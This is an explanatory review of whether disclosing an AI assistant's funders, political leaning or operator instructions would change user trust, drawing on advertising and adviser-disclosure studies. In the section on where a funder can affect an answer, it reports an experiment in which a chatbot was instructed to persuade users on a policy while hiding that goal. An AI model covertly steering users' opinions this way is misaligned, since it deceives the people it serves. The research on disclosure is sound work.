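# Funder and Ideology Disclosure for AI Assistants: Would It Change User Trust?

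## Background: four kinds of disclosure and how their effects are measured

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People ask them which product to buy and what to make of a policy. The answers usually don't disclose who pays for the service, which way its answers lean politically, or what its operator has told it to promote. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed notices that would supply this information. Much of the evidence on whether users would notice them and act on them comes from older media, and the experiments on chatbots are recent.

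Take an invented case. A woman asks an assistant whether a tax on sugary drinks would make people in her city healthier. The assistant replies that the tax would raise prices, that its effect on health is uncertain, and that the city would do better to spend money on school sport. Four different notices could accompany that reply:

- An AI-identity label: "You are chatting with an AI." She learns that no person wrote the answer, and nothing more.
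- A funder disclosure: "Soft-drink manufacturers help pay for this service." She learns who owns, finances or pays to influence the source.
- An ideology disclosure: "Independent raters place this assistant's answers on economic policy to the right of centre." She learns of a political leaning, from an outside rater or from the company itself.
- An intent disclosure: "The operator has instructed this assistant to argue against drinks taxes." She learns what the system is supposed to make her believe or do.

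A "provenance label" is any notice about where content came from, including AI-identity labels and funder disclosures. Intent disclosures can be worded bluntly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed some participants a banner with the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

### Where a funder can affect an answer

Money can influence an assistant's answers at several points. A developer trains the underlying model on a large body of text and then adjusts it using ratings of its answers, so whoever picks the text and writes the rating guidelines can bias the model. The operator, who may be a different company, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the system prompt told the model to persuade the user to support a given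 policy, to lead with evidence, and not to reveal that goal. Many assistants also search the web or a private database before answering, so the choice of sources can affect the answer too. An advertiser can also pay for its product to appear in the reply.

No single notice covers all of this. An operator can quote a system prompt word for word, but a slant (a systematic tilt towards one political side) acquired in training may not come from any written instruction. An outside rater could still detect the slant by testing the assistant's answers, without knowing its cause.

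### From display to use

Designers of safety warnings faced the same problem decades ago. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a chain that runs from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) explains that any stage can be a bottleneck, and a warning that stalls at one stage does less good or none. For a notice on an assistant's answer, the chain has six steps: someone shows it, and the user notices it, understands it, learns something new from it, believes it, and applies it to the answer.

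In a laboratory, researchers can easily ensure that a disclosure is displayed because they control the screen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made participants stay on the notice for at least ten seconds before they could continue. Display isn't guaranteed in commercial products, so an auditor has to check that the disclosure appears. The OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* lists small phone screens among the obstacles, along with businesses that aim for technical compliance rather than informing anyone.

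The noticing rate is the share of people shown a label who can afterwards report having seen it. Researchers mostly measure it with a recall question. In *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsorship labels and found one that tracked viewers' eyes instead, counting 80 milliseconds on the label as attention. But people can glance at a label without reading it, and they can also misremember seeing one. Of the participants to whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed no label, 29.5% later said they had seen one. A noticing rate of 40% would be much less impressive against that baseline. Wogalter and colleagues report that the more often people meet a warning, the less likely they are to notice it again, so a single laboratory session probably overstates how often users would notice a label shown to them every day.

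To test understanding, researchers ask people what the notice means. For safety symbols, an American standard requires 85% of the general public to understand them, and an international standard requires 67%. The phrase "funded in part by" could easily fail such a test, since a reader might take it to mean ownership, advertising or a charitable grant.

Label designers most easily forget the novelty step, which is whether a label gives people information they didn't already have. Researchers can measure novelty by asking people who saw no notice what they already believed. If nearly all of a chatbot's users know it is a chatbot, an AI-identity label gives them nothing new to act on, however large the type.

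Researchers measure belief by asking users to rate whether they think the notice is accurate and complete. Wogalter and colleagues cite evidence that the source named on a warning affects how believable people find it. That is awkward for funder and intent disclosures, because the party making the statement often has a reason to slant it.

The last step is the hardest for the user. The woman with the question about drinks has to connect the manufacturers' money with the claim that health effects are uncertain, and then decide how far to discount that claim. Researchers look for changes in attitudes and choices, and ask participants whether they argued back in their heads, which psychologists call counterarguing. Wogalter and colleagues consider observed behaviour in real settings the ideal measure, and stated intentions a substitute when observing behaviour is too expensive or risky.

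Losses along the chain compound. Suppose the disclosure appears for every user, half notice it, 80% of those understand it, half of those learn something new from it, 80% of those believe it, and half of those apply it. Then 8 in 100 users change how they treat the answer.

Some disclosures do change what people do. Since 1997 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites research in which revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The grade is simple, and people see it where they decide whether to eat. Hospital report cards have had less effect, since most patients ignore them and ask their doctor or family instead. The restaurant grades also show that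 disclosure can change what the discloser does. An AI operator that has to name its sponsors might turn some of them away, which would help even users who never read the notice. An experiment that observes only users cannot detect this effect.

### Trust, reliance, persuasion and calibration

Trust is a user's stated belief that a source is reliable and well intentioned, which researchers usually measure on a survey scale. Reliance is acting on the source's advice, whatever the user says about trusting it. The distinction draws heavily on research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

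People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly relied on an assistant more but did not trust it more.

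A persuasion effect is the change that a message or conversation causes in a person's attitude or choice. Yazan and colleagues measured it separately from reliance. Their participants approved or rejected a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The study measured persuasion by the shift in participants' confidence in the experts, and reliance by whether they changed their decision. Changes in the assistant's style affected persuasion but had no detectable effect on reliance.

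Calibration is the match between how often users accept a source's answers and how often those answers are right. Lee and See use the word for the match between trust and a system's capabilities, which is harder to count. A match on average is not enough, because someone who accepts 80% of answers at random from a source that is right 80% of the time is not distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

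An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. One hundred users each ask a question of the assistant partly funded by drinks manufacturers. Eighty answers are right and 20 are wrong, and most of the wrong ones concern drinks. A decision counts as sound if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Situation | Average trust (1–7) | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) |
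|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 5.5 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Notice; users say they trust less but behave as before | 4.5 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Notice; users grow wary of everything | 4.5 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 44 |
| Notice; users grow wary of answers about drinks | 4.5 | 60 | 56 | 4 | 72 |

A trust survey would show the same one-point drop in all three cases with a notice, even though nothing else has changed in one, users are worse off in another, and they are better off in the third. Lower trust is therefore not in itself a success. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust is valuable to those who give it only when they place it well, and that misplaced mistrust also does damage. For example, parents who wrongly feared the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. Fung and colleagues make a similar distinction for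 public policy. A disclosure rule has effects when it changes what people do, but it is effective only when that change serves the rule's purpose.

Calibration would be the best measure, but it requires knowing which answers are correct. A researcher can check whether a recommended camera has the features an assistant listed, but can't check in the same way whether "the city should not tax sugary drinks" is right, although some of the factual claims behind it are checkable. Research on political questions therefore often measures effects on trust and persuasion instead. A smaller persuasion effect is also ambiguous, because the arguments that users resisted may have been good ones.

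### Why disclosure should matter

Two theories give reasons to expect an effect. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) observe that people learn over a lifetime what advertisers and salespeople want and which tactics they use, and draw on this to cope with later attempts. Persuasion knowledge is the awareness that someone is trying to persuade, and how. People can't use it against an attempt they don't recognise, so on this account a disclosure acts as a trigger. The user recognises a sales pitch, reads more critically and is less easily persuaded. Researchers test this by, for instance, asking participants how aware they were during a conversation that their partner was trying to persuade them.

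Source credibility is the idea that people weigh a message by how expert and honest they think its source is. On this view, a disclosure matters because it changes who the source appears to be.

The theories make the same prediction about the drinks manufacturers but differ on other disclosures. If disclosures work through persuasion knowledge, an intent disclosure should have the most effect and an AI-identity label very little, since users can know that a machine wrote the answer without knowing its purpose. If they work through credibility, the effect depends on who is named in the notice, and "A children's hospital funds this service" might well raise trust. An ideology disclosure could raise trust among users who share the leaning and lower it among everyone else. That would be a poor result for calibration because, as Raees and Papangelis warn, people may put high trust in a system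 that agrees with them without assessing its advice.

### Reading the experiments

A few statistical terms recur in this research. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign notices to participants at random, so if large groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the notice rather than the kind of people in each group. Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, which stops them from picking the most flattering result afterwards. The standardised effect, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a limit fixed in advance. Ruling out such effects is a much stronger finding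 than "no significant difference", since a study can miss a real effect by being too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limit for persuasion at 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, which corresponds to a d of about 0.15, given the standard deviation of 24.5 points in their pilot.

Randomisation makes people who were due to see a label comparable with people who were not, but it doesn't make those who noticed the label comparable with those who missed it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe studies in which a label made a difference only among viewers who remembered it, and those viewers may have been more attentive or more sceptical to begin with. A safer method divides the average effect on the whole group by the share who noticed the label. If a label lowers persuasion by 3 points overall and 60% of people noticed it, the effect on those who noticed is 5 points, provided that the label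 had no effect on the rest and that false memories have not inflated the 60%.

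## Sponsorship labels on news articles and influencer posts

A sponsorship label discloses the funding behind a single message. For example, a newspaper prints "paid advertisement from" and a bank's name above an article about online banking, or an influencer (someone with a large social media following) adds #ad to a photograph of a blender. In news, this is called native advertising because the advertisement looks like the articles around it. A paid recommendation in a chatbot's answer would likewise have the same style as the unpaid ones, and a label might be the only way to tell them apart.

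### What the rules require and how often labels appear

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issues guidance on sponsorship labels. Its main demands, quoted in *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), are that advertisers put a disclosure "as close as possible to where users will look first", in type that is easy to read and in a shade that stands out from the background. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans as misleading any editorial content that promotes a product if a trader paid for it and neither the content nor the images or sounds make that clear.

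Publishers label sponsored content in many ways, including "partner content", "in association with" and "brought to you by". Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, cite evidence that some publishers toned down their labels after advertisers, who are their customers, complained that readers spotted the labels too easily.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Papadogiannakis and colleagues crawled 450 news websites from three locations and followed about 186,000 advertising links. Just over a third of the sites carried advertisements leading to what they call problematic advertorials, which are sales pages made to look like articles, on domains with signs of deception or security risk. Many of these pages disclosed that they were advertisements. A short banner such as "Advertorial" was typically at the very top, but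 the full explanation was typically 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of the explanations fell below the minimum contrast for normal text in web accessibility standards, and 69% of banners and explanations were in type smaller than the page's median. These pages come from the disreputable end of the market and are not on the news sites themselves, so they are poor evidence of how newspapers label their own sponsored articles. They do show that an advertiser can include a disclosure that most readers are unlikely to see.

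Influencers often omit sponsorship labels. *New Study Finds that Over 95% of Sponsored Influencer Posts on Twitter* (INFORMS, 2025) summarises research from the journal *Marketing Science*, which found that more than 95% of sponsored posts on Twitter, now X, had no disclosure. Posts for younger brands were less likely to have one, and many consumers could not detect the sponsorship without it. The figure is an estimate because hidden sponsorship cannot be observed directly. It relies on software trained to recognise sponsored posts, with a correction for the software's errors. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) links differences in disclosure between countries to national regulation.

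If the Twitter figure is even roughly right, the lack of labels matters more than any aspect of their design, because even a perfect label can help only on the one sponsored post in twenty that carries it.

### How few readers recognise a sponsored article

Amazeen and Wojdynski tested what happens when the label does appear. In early 2017 they showed 800 US adults, a sample that matched the national population, a web page with a 515-word article about Americans banking on their phones. The article was a real Bank of America advertisement. Most participants saw it with a sponsorship label, while a small control group saw the same text with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display advertisement in the middle.

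The researchers varied the label's wording ("partner content", "sponsored content" or "paid advertisement from" the sponsor), its visual prominence, and whether the bank's logo appeared. They also varied the publisher. Some participants saw the article on Vox, a digital-only outlet. The rest saw it in a newspaper that suited their politics (the *New York Times* for liberals and the *Wall Street Journal* for conservatives), so that hostility to the paper would not distort the results.

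Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether there had been any advertising on the page, and 48% said yes. The researchers then asked where it was and why it looked like advertising. Only 9% of those who had seen the sponsored article identified it as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that the measure may have missed a few people who took "advertising" to mean banners, but earlier experiments had also often found recognition rates below 20%.

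Wording made the largest difference. Compared with "partner content", the words "paid advertisement from" multiplied the odds of recognition by 3.66, and "sponsored content" multiplied them by 3.01. A more prominent label roughly doubled the odds. A logo multiplied them by 1.64, although the evidence for that was weaker. When few readers recognise the advertising to begin with, even large increases in the odds can leave most of them unaware. If the three features work independently and the groups were of equal size, the average recognition rate of 9% implies a rate of about 2% under the weakest design and about 20% under the strongest.

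Participants who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.92 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among those who did not. They also liked the publisher less, at 4.08 against 4.49. Across everyone who saw a sponsored article, however, credibility averaged 4.41, close to the control group's 4.33. So few people recognised the advertisement that their lower ratings hardly affected the average.

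Recognition may not have caused the half-point gap. Only about 65 people recognised the advertisement, and they were younger and better educated than the rest. They also felt warmer towards journalism in general (60 on a 100-point scale, against 51) and cooler towards advertising (34 against 46). Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who recognise an advertisement posing as news appreciate real journalism more. It is just as possible that people who already value journalism read news pages more carefully.

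Any harm to the publisher may also be short-lived, because many readers do not remember who published the article. Later in the same session, only 27% of those who had read it on Vox could pick out Vox as the publisher from a list of five, compared with 40% for the two newspapers.

### What labels do on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 61 papers with 57 separate data sets, covering blogs, social media posts, sponsored articles and product placement on television. It included only studies that compared people who saw a label with people who did not. It expressed each effect as a correlation from −1 to 1, where zero means the label made no difference. The table also gives the approximate standardised effect, d, for groups of equal size.

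| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate d | Data sets | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 | 19 | Strong |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 | 0.53 | 17 | Strong |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 | 0.22 | 10 | Significant |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 | −0.27 | 26 | Significant |
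| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 | 33 | Significant |
| Evaluation of the source | −0.05 | −0.11 | 11 | Weak |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 | −0.05 | 19 | None |

Labels inform people, with medium-sized effects on recognition and understanding, the two components of persuasion knowledge that the researchers measured. The effects on credibility and attitude to the brand are about half as large. Opinions of the source itself, such as the blogger or the platform, barely fall. Intentions do not change detectably, even though that estimate draws on by far the largest pool of participants, about 138,000 people.

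Eisend and colleagues also modelled how the effects come about. In their model, recognising an advertisement made people more likely to remember the brand but had no overall effect on how much they liked it. Understanding that the content was meant to persuade them lowered their opinion of the brand and its credibility. This fits the prediction that disclosing the purpose of content will have more effect than only identifying its type. The support is modest, because some links in the model rest on only three or four correlations, and nobody randomly assigned participants to understand an advertiser's intent.

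### Wording, timing and awareness

The effects varied a lot between studies, and the wording of the label accounts for some of that variation. Labels with the word "advertising" had about twice the effect on recognition that other labels did (a correlation of 0.42 against 0.20). Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade also had about twice the effect on understanding (0.45 against 0.20).

In the pooled results, plainer labels did not damage credibility more than vaguer ones. Credibility did not fall when the label contained the word "advertising" (0.01), but it fell under other labels (−0.15). Mentioning persuasive intent made no significant difference to credibility. Publishers who choose vague wording to protect their reputation may therefore be making their labels less clear without gaining any protection.

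Timing had an even larger effect on credibility. The correlation between disclosure and credibility was −0.42 when people learned of the sponsorship only after seeing the content, against −0.01 for labels at other times. Labels that appeared during the content had no effect on credibility. After a late disclosure, people have to reconsider something they have already taken at face value, and they can feel tricked. For an assistant, this would favour a notice beside the paid recommendation over one shown after the conversation ends.

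Labels also increased recognition more in samples in which everyone was aware of them, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.21 in other samples. Awareness did not significantly change the labels' effect on credibility.

Labels helped adults recognise advertising but barely helped children and adolescents (0.30 against 0.02). They reduced credibility mainly in American samples (−0.23, against −0.03 elsewhere). The harm to brands shrank over the years the studies covered, perhaps because people had become used to labels.

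All of these comparisons need some caution because Eisend and colleagues tested each condition separately, and the studies that used late labels may have differed from the others in other ways, such as country or product. The encouraging credibility result for labels that used the word "advertising" comes from only six estimates.

### Influencer posts and behaviour outside the laboratory

*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 251 papers that looks at influencers alone, found that disclosing a sponsorship had practically no average effect. Disclosure had correlations of −0.01 with consumers' attitudes, 0.01 with engagement (likes, comments and similar responses) and 0.06 with intention to buy. None of these differed significantly from zero, and the plausible range for attitudes was −0.09 to 0.07. By comparison, identifying with an influencer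 had a correlation of 0.53 with favourable attitudes. The papers contained no usable estimates of disclosure's effect on actual purchases or sales.

The average effect is zero, but the results varied far more than chance would explain, with gains in some studies and losses in others. The review chapter *Sponsored!* also reports negative, null and positive effects on persuasion, depending on factors such as the label's prominence, its wording, and how strongly the audience identifies with the influencer. That identification may explain part of the variation. In a model by Pan and colleagues, people who identified strongly with an influencer showed less persuasion knowledge. Fans may also be pleased to see that an influencer they like has found a sponsor.

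Field data are just as divided. Researchers who analysed a large set of influencer posts from Facebook and Instagram concluded that explicit disclosure made users more aware of the advertising but also won their favour, because it made the sponsorship transparent. Their two online experiments supported that explanation. According to MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads*, research published in February 2026 by the analytics company HypeAuditor and the Influencer Marketing Trade Body also found that Instagram posts with #ad drew more likes and comments on average than commercial posts without a disclosure hashtag. The trade body has an interest in that conclusion because it wants its members to disclose.

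Another field study, combined with three experiments, found that users were most likely to see a post as advertising when the disclosure came through the platform's own tool for branded content. Users who saw the post as advertising tended to trust the influencer less and engage less. One possible reason is that people may take a hashtag in the influencer's own words as candour, but see a platform label as more like a warning. The platform's label is also harder to overlook, which could produce the same result even if it doesn't change how people judge the influencer's honesty.

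None of this field evidence is as clean as a randomised experiment. Influencers choose whether to disclose, and those with loyal followers or attractive sponsors may be more willing to. If most sponsored posts are unlabelled, a comparison group of seemingly unsponsored posts will contain many hidden advertisements. Disclosure rules can also change the posts as well as the reactions to them. Ershov and Mitchell (2021), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, point out that theory does not clearly predict how disclosure regulation will affect content, engagement or users' welfare.

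Even so, labelled posts outside the laboratory often draw no less engagement than unlabelled ones, although surveys show that labels reduce credibility slightly on average. Engagement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because liking a post takes little effort, comments may be hostile, and neither shows that anyone bought the product. But the survey experiments also found no detectable change in intentions, so a gap between people's opinion of a source and their willingness to act on it appears even in the laboratory.

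### When disclosure earns trust

The best evidence that disclosure can help a source comes from an Antwerp study. In *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites*, Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019) showed 453 people a sponsored article about drinking water during exercise, on the site of an invented national news outlet. Each participant saw one of four labels. The vaguest was "partner content", and the second was "Sponsored by Spa Water". The other two added an explanation to the second label, either that the site's journalists had played no part in creating the article or that advertising revenue helped fund the site's journalism.

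Fuller labels were much easier to notice. Only 4% of participants recalled the disclosure when it read "partner content", compared with 29% for "Sponsored by Spa Water", 46% for the explanation about authorship and 42% for the one about revenue. Overall, 76% recognised that there was advertising on the page. This figure is probably more comparable to the 48% in the American experiment who said that the page contained some advertising than to the 9% reported there. The Antwerp participants were also mostly graduates, whom the researchers had found through students' personal networks.

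Krouwer and colleagues then told everyone that the article was an advertisement, showed them the label again and asked what they thought. On a seven-point scale, perceived transparency rose from 3.34 for "partner content" to 4.16 for the line naming the sponsor, 4.45 with the explanation about authorship and 4.64 with the one about revenue. The two explanations also raised the credibility of advertisers and news websites compared with the sponsor's name alone. The sponsor's name did not directly improve either credibility rating compared with "partner content".

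The four labels produced no significant overall difference in the credibility of native advertising itself. The researchers found an indirect effect, in which fuller labels raised perceived transparency and people who perceived more transparency gave higher credibility ratings. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect, because someone inclined to think well of news sites may call them both transparent and credible, whatever the label.

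Every group in the experiment had a label, and everybody knew about the advertising before giving an opinion. The experiment therefore shows that once people know about a sponsorship, a full explanation leaves a better impression than a vague phrase, but it can't show that disclosure earns more trust than silence. This is compatible with the findings of Eisend and colleagues, who compared a label with no label. Many people in their unlabelled groups would have taken the content for independent work, so the label gave the other groups a reason to trust the source less.

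Readers' prior beliefs thus explain much of the conflict between the results. Disclosure is likely to reduce trust in a source that people had assumed was independent, especially if they find out late. It can increase trust when people already know or suspect that money is involved, because they then learn little about the money from the label but a good deal about the source's willingness to be open. An assistant will probably lose trust when it first names a sponsor if its users think its recommendations are neutral, but a clear label could improve its standing if they already assume that companies pay for placement.

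Trust earned this way is not always deserved. In the Antwerp experiment, the explanation about revenue produced the highest credibility for advertisers, at 4.14 compared with 3.79 for the sponsor's name alone. Yet people who read it were no better at understanding who had written the article than those who saw only the sponsor's name. The explanation about authorship did improve that understanding, and it produced the highest credibility for news websites, but advertisers' credibility was lower than with the revenue explanation. A company that can choose its own wording has a commercial reason to tell users that sponsors keep the service running, even if users need to know whether a sponsor influenced the answer.

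## Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

An AI assistant is more like an adviser than a sponsored article. The user describes a problem, often has less information about it than the assistant, and gets a recommendation for that case. People already use AI this way when money is at stake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get information about investments.

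An adviser has a conflict of interest when something that benefits the adviser would be bad for the client. Disclosing the conflict raises a problem, because an adviser who knows that the client will see a warning can change the advice. A label on an article does not raise this problem, because the article is finished before anyone reads the label.

### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers can react in this way. The full figures are in Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

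The researchers recruited 147 students and randomly assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. In each of six rounds, an adviser who knew that a jar of coins held between $10 and $30 examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote an estimate. Advisers also privately recorded their own best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimator.

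All estimators earned more for accuracy, from $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value down to nothing for one more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, and their estimators saw a note disclosing this. The other advisers earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Half of these advisers' estimators were not told about the conflict. The rest saw a note, in large bold type directly below the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

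The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results per jar.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
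| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict about $7 more. Estimators who saw the disclosure went 25% below the suggestion, compared with 17% for those who didn't, although a difference of that size could be chance. They would have needed to go about 30% below it to match the estimates people made without disclosure.

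Estimators therefore made larger errors when the conflict was disclosed, a statistically significant difference. They also earned 34 cents less per round, while advisers earned 36 cents more, but both differences fall just short of statistical significance.

Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators closer to the truth, which complicates the result. Cain therefore recalculated everyone's pay as if each jar had held what the advisers without a conflict privately guessed. On that basis, disclosure cost estimators 47 cents per round and earned advisers an extra 52 cents, and both differences were significant.

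A second experiment, with 261 people, used local house prices, which participants could judge better. Advisers wrote the disclosure by hand and kept the same client for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

### Why advice gets worse and clients correct too little

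Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. In moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In strategic exaggeration, they expect the client to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. The coin-jar results fit both explanations, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined each in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

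Even with a disclosure, clients have trouble correcting for an adviser's bias. Estimators knew from the note which way the adviser wanted to push them, but not how far the adviser had gone. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, an effect called anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, which is close to an intent disclosure. Others read that the source wanted a low answer, that the figure was random, or that the source might have had some motive. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

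### Following advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also pressure the client. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice, A or B, and rolled it for a prize. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Choosers saw the full list of prizes and the adviser's written recommendation, then decided while the adviser watched.

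When advisers had no conflict of interest, 93% of choosers took die A, the better die. Other advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser took die B. When choosers didn't know about this incentive, 42% took die B. When advisers had to disclose it to them in writing, 76% took die B.

Disclosure reduced trust, however. Among choosers whose advisers recommended die B, agreement that the adviser had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, and discomfort about refusing rose from 2.57 to 3.14. The prizes were small, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with more valuable ones, disclosure still raised the share taking the worse die from 30% to 75%.

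The researchers call this the panhandler effect. Once both sides know that the adviser gains from a choice, the disclosure works like a request for a favour. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) adds that people can also feel pressure to follow the advice because refusing it after a disclosure can look like an accusation of bias. In the paper's field experiment, a man on a ferry offered passengers who completed a survey a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he also mentioned that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less.

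The pressure to comply depends on who discloses the conflict and whether the adviser is watching. In one die-roll experiment, 84% of choosers followed a recommendation to take the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when the researchers disclosed it privately. In another, 88% complied in front of an adviser who had disclosed, but only 50% kept the worse die once the adviser had left and they could reconsider. Disclosure still increased compliance among people who made their only decision in private, with 59% following the bad advice after disclosure and 15% without it. Their advisers would still learn the outcome later, from whether a voucher arrived.

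These experiments give only mixed support to moral licensing. Disclosure did not significantly increase the share of advisers who recommended die B, perhaps because most already did so without disclosure. In the first experiment, however, advisers whose choosers took die B could privately pick a die for themselves. Only 33% of those with a secret conflict took the better die, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed. The researchers suggest that advisers with a secret conflict were trying to convince themselves that their advice had been fair. The difference was smaller in the experiment with larger prizes and could have been due to chance.

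### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all these experiments, conflicted advisers had no way to give up the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers do so. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Their clients saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 if they estimated the number to within 10 dots.

When advisers had to accept a conflict, disclosure again backfired, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. Other advisers could choose between being paid $5 if the client was accurate and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they knew the client would see their choice. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients with an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%.

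Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, but clients in that group received a notice whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Outside a laboratory, clients can much more easily miss that an adviser hasn't disclosed anything.

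Clients in these experiments did better mainly because fewer advisers had a conflict, much as diners benefited when hygiene grades led restaurants to improve. Clients whose advisers accepted the conflict and disclosed it still tended to get inflated advice.

### Later evidence

Disclosure can also raise trust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews evidence that people may take an admission of bias as a sign of expertise. In one experiment, about 450 men watched a video of a surgeon explaining treatments for prostate cancer. Of those who heard the surgeon admit a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not. Other studies suggest that the effect of disclosure on advisers depends on professional norms. Disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and made it worse where the norm was to pursue profit.

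A randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic followed much of the advice from the laboratory work. The hospital, not the doctor, sent patients a letter before their appointment about the doctor's financial ties to industry. Among patients who were due to get the letter, 57% knew about the ties afterwards, but the letter had no significant effect on trust or missed appointments. The result shows that people can notice and understand a disclosure without acting on it. It doesn't prove that these patients misjudged the risk, since they may have had good reason to keep a doctor they knew.

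Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that favourable laboratory results carry over to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a real adviser may be biased without knowing it. Disclosure can also worsen calibration by making people too distrustful. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found across six experiments that it lowers trust even in advisers who give good advice.

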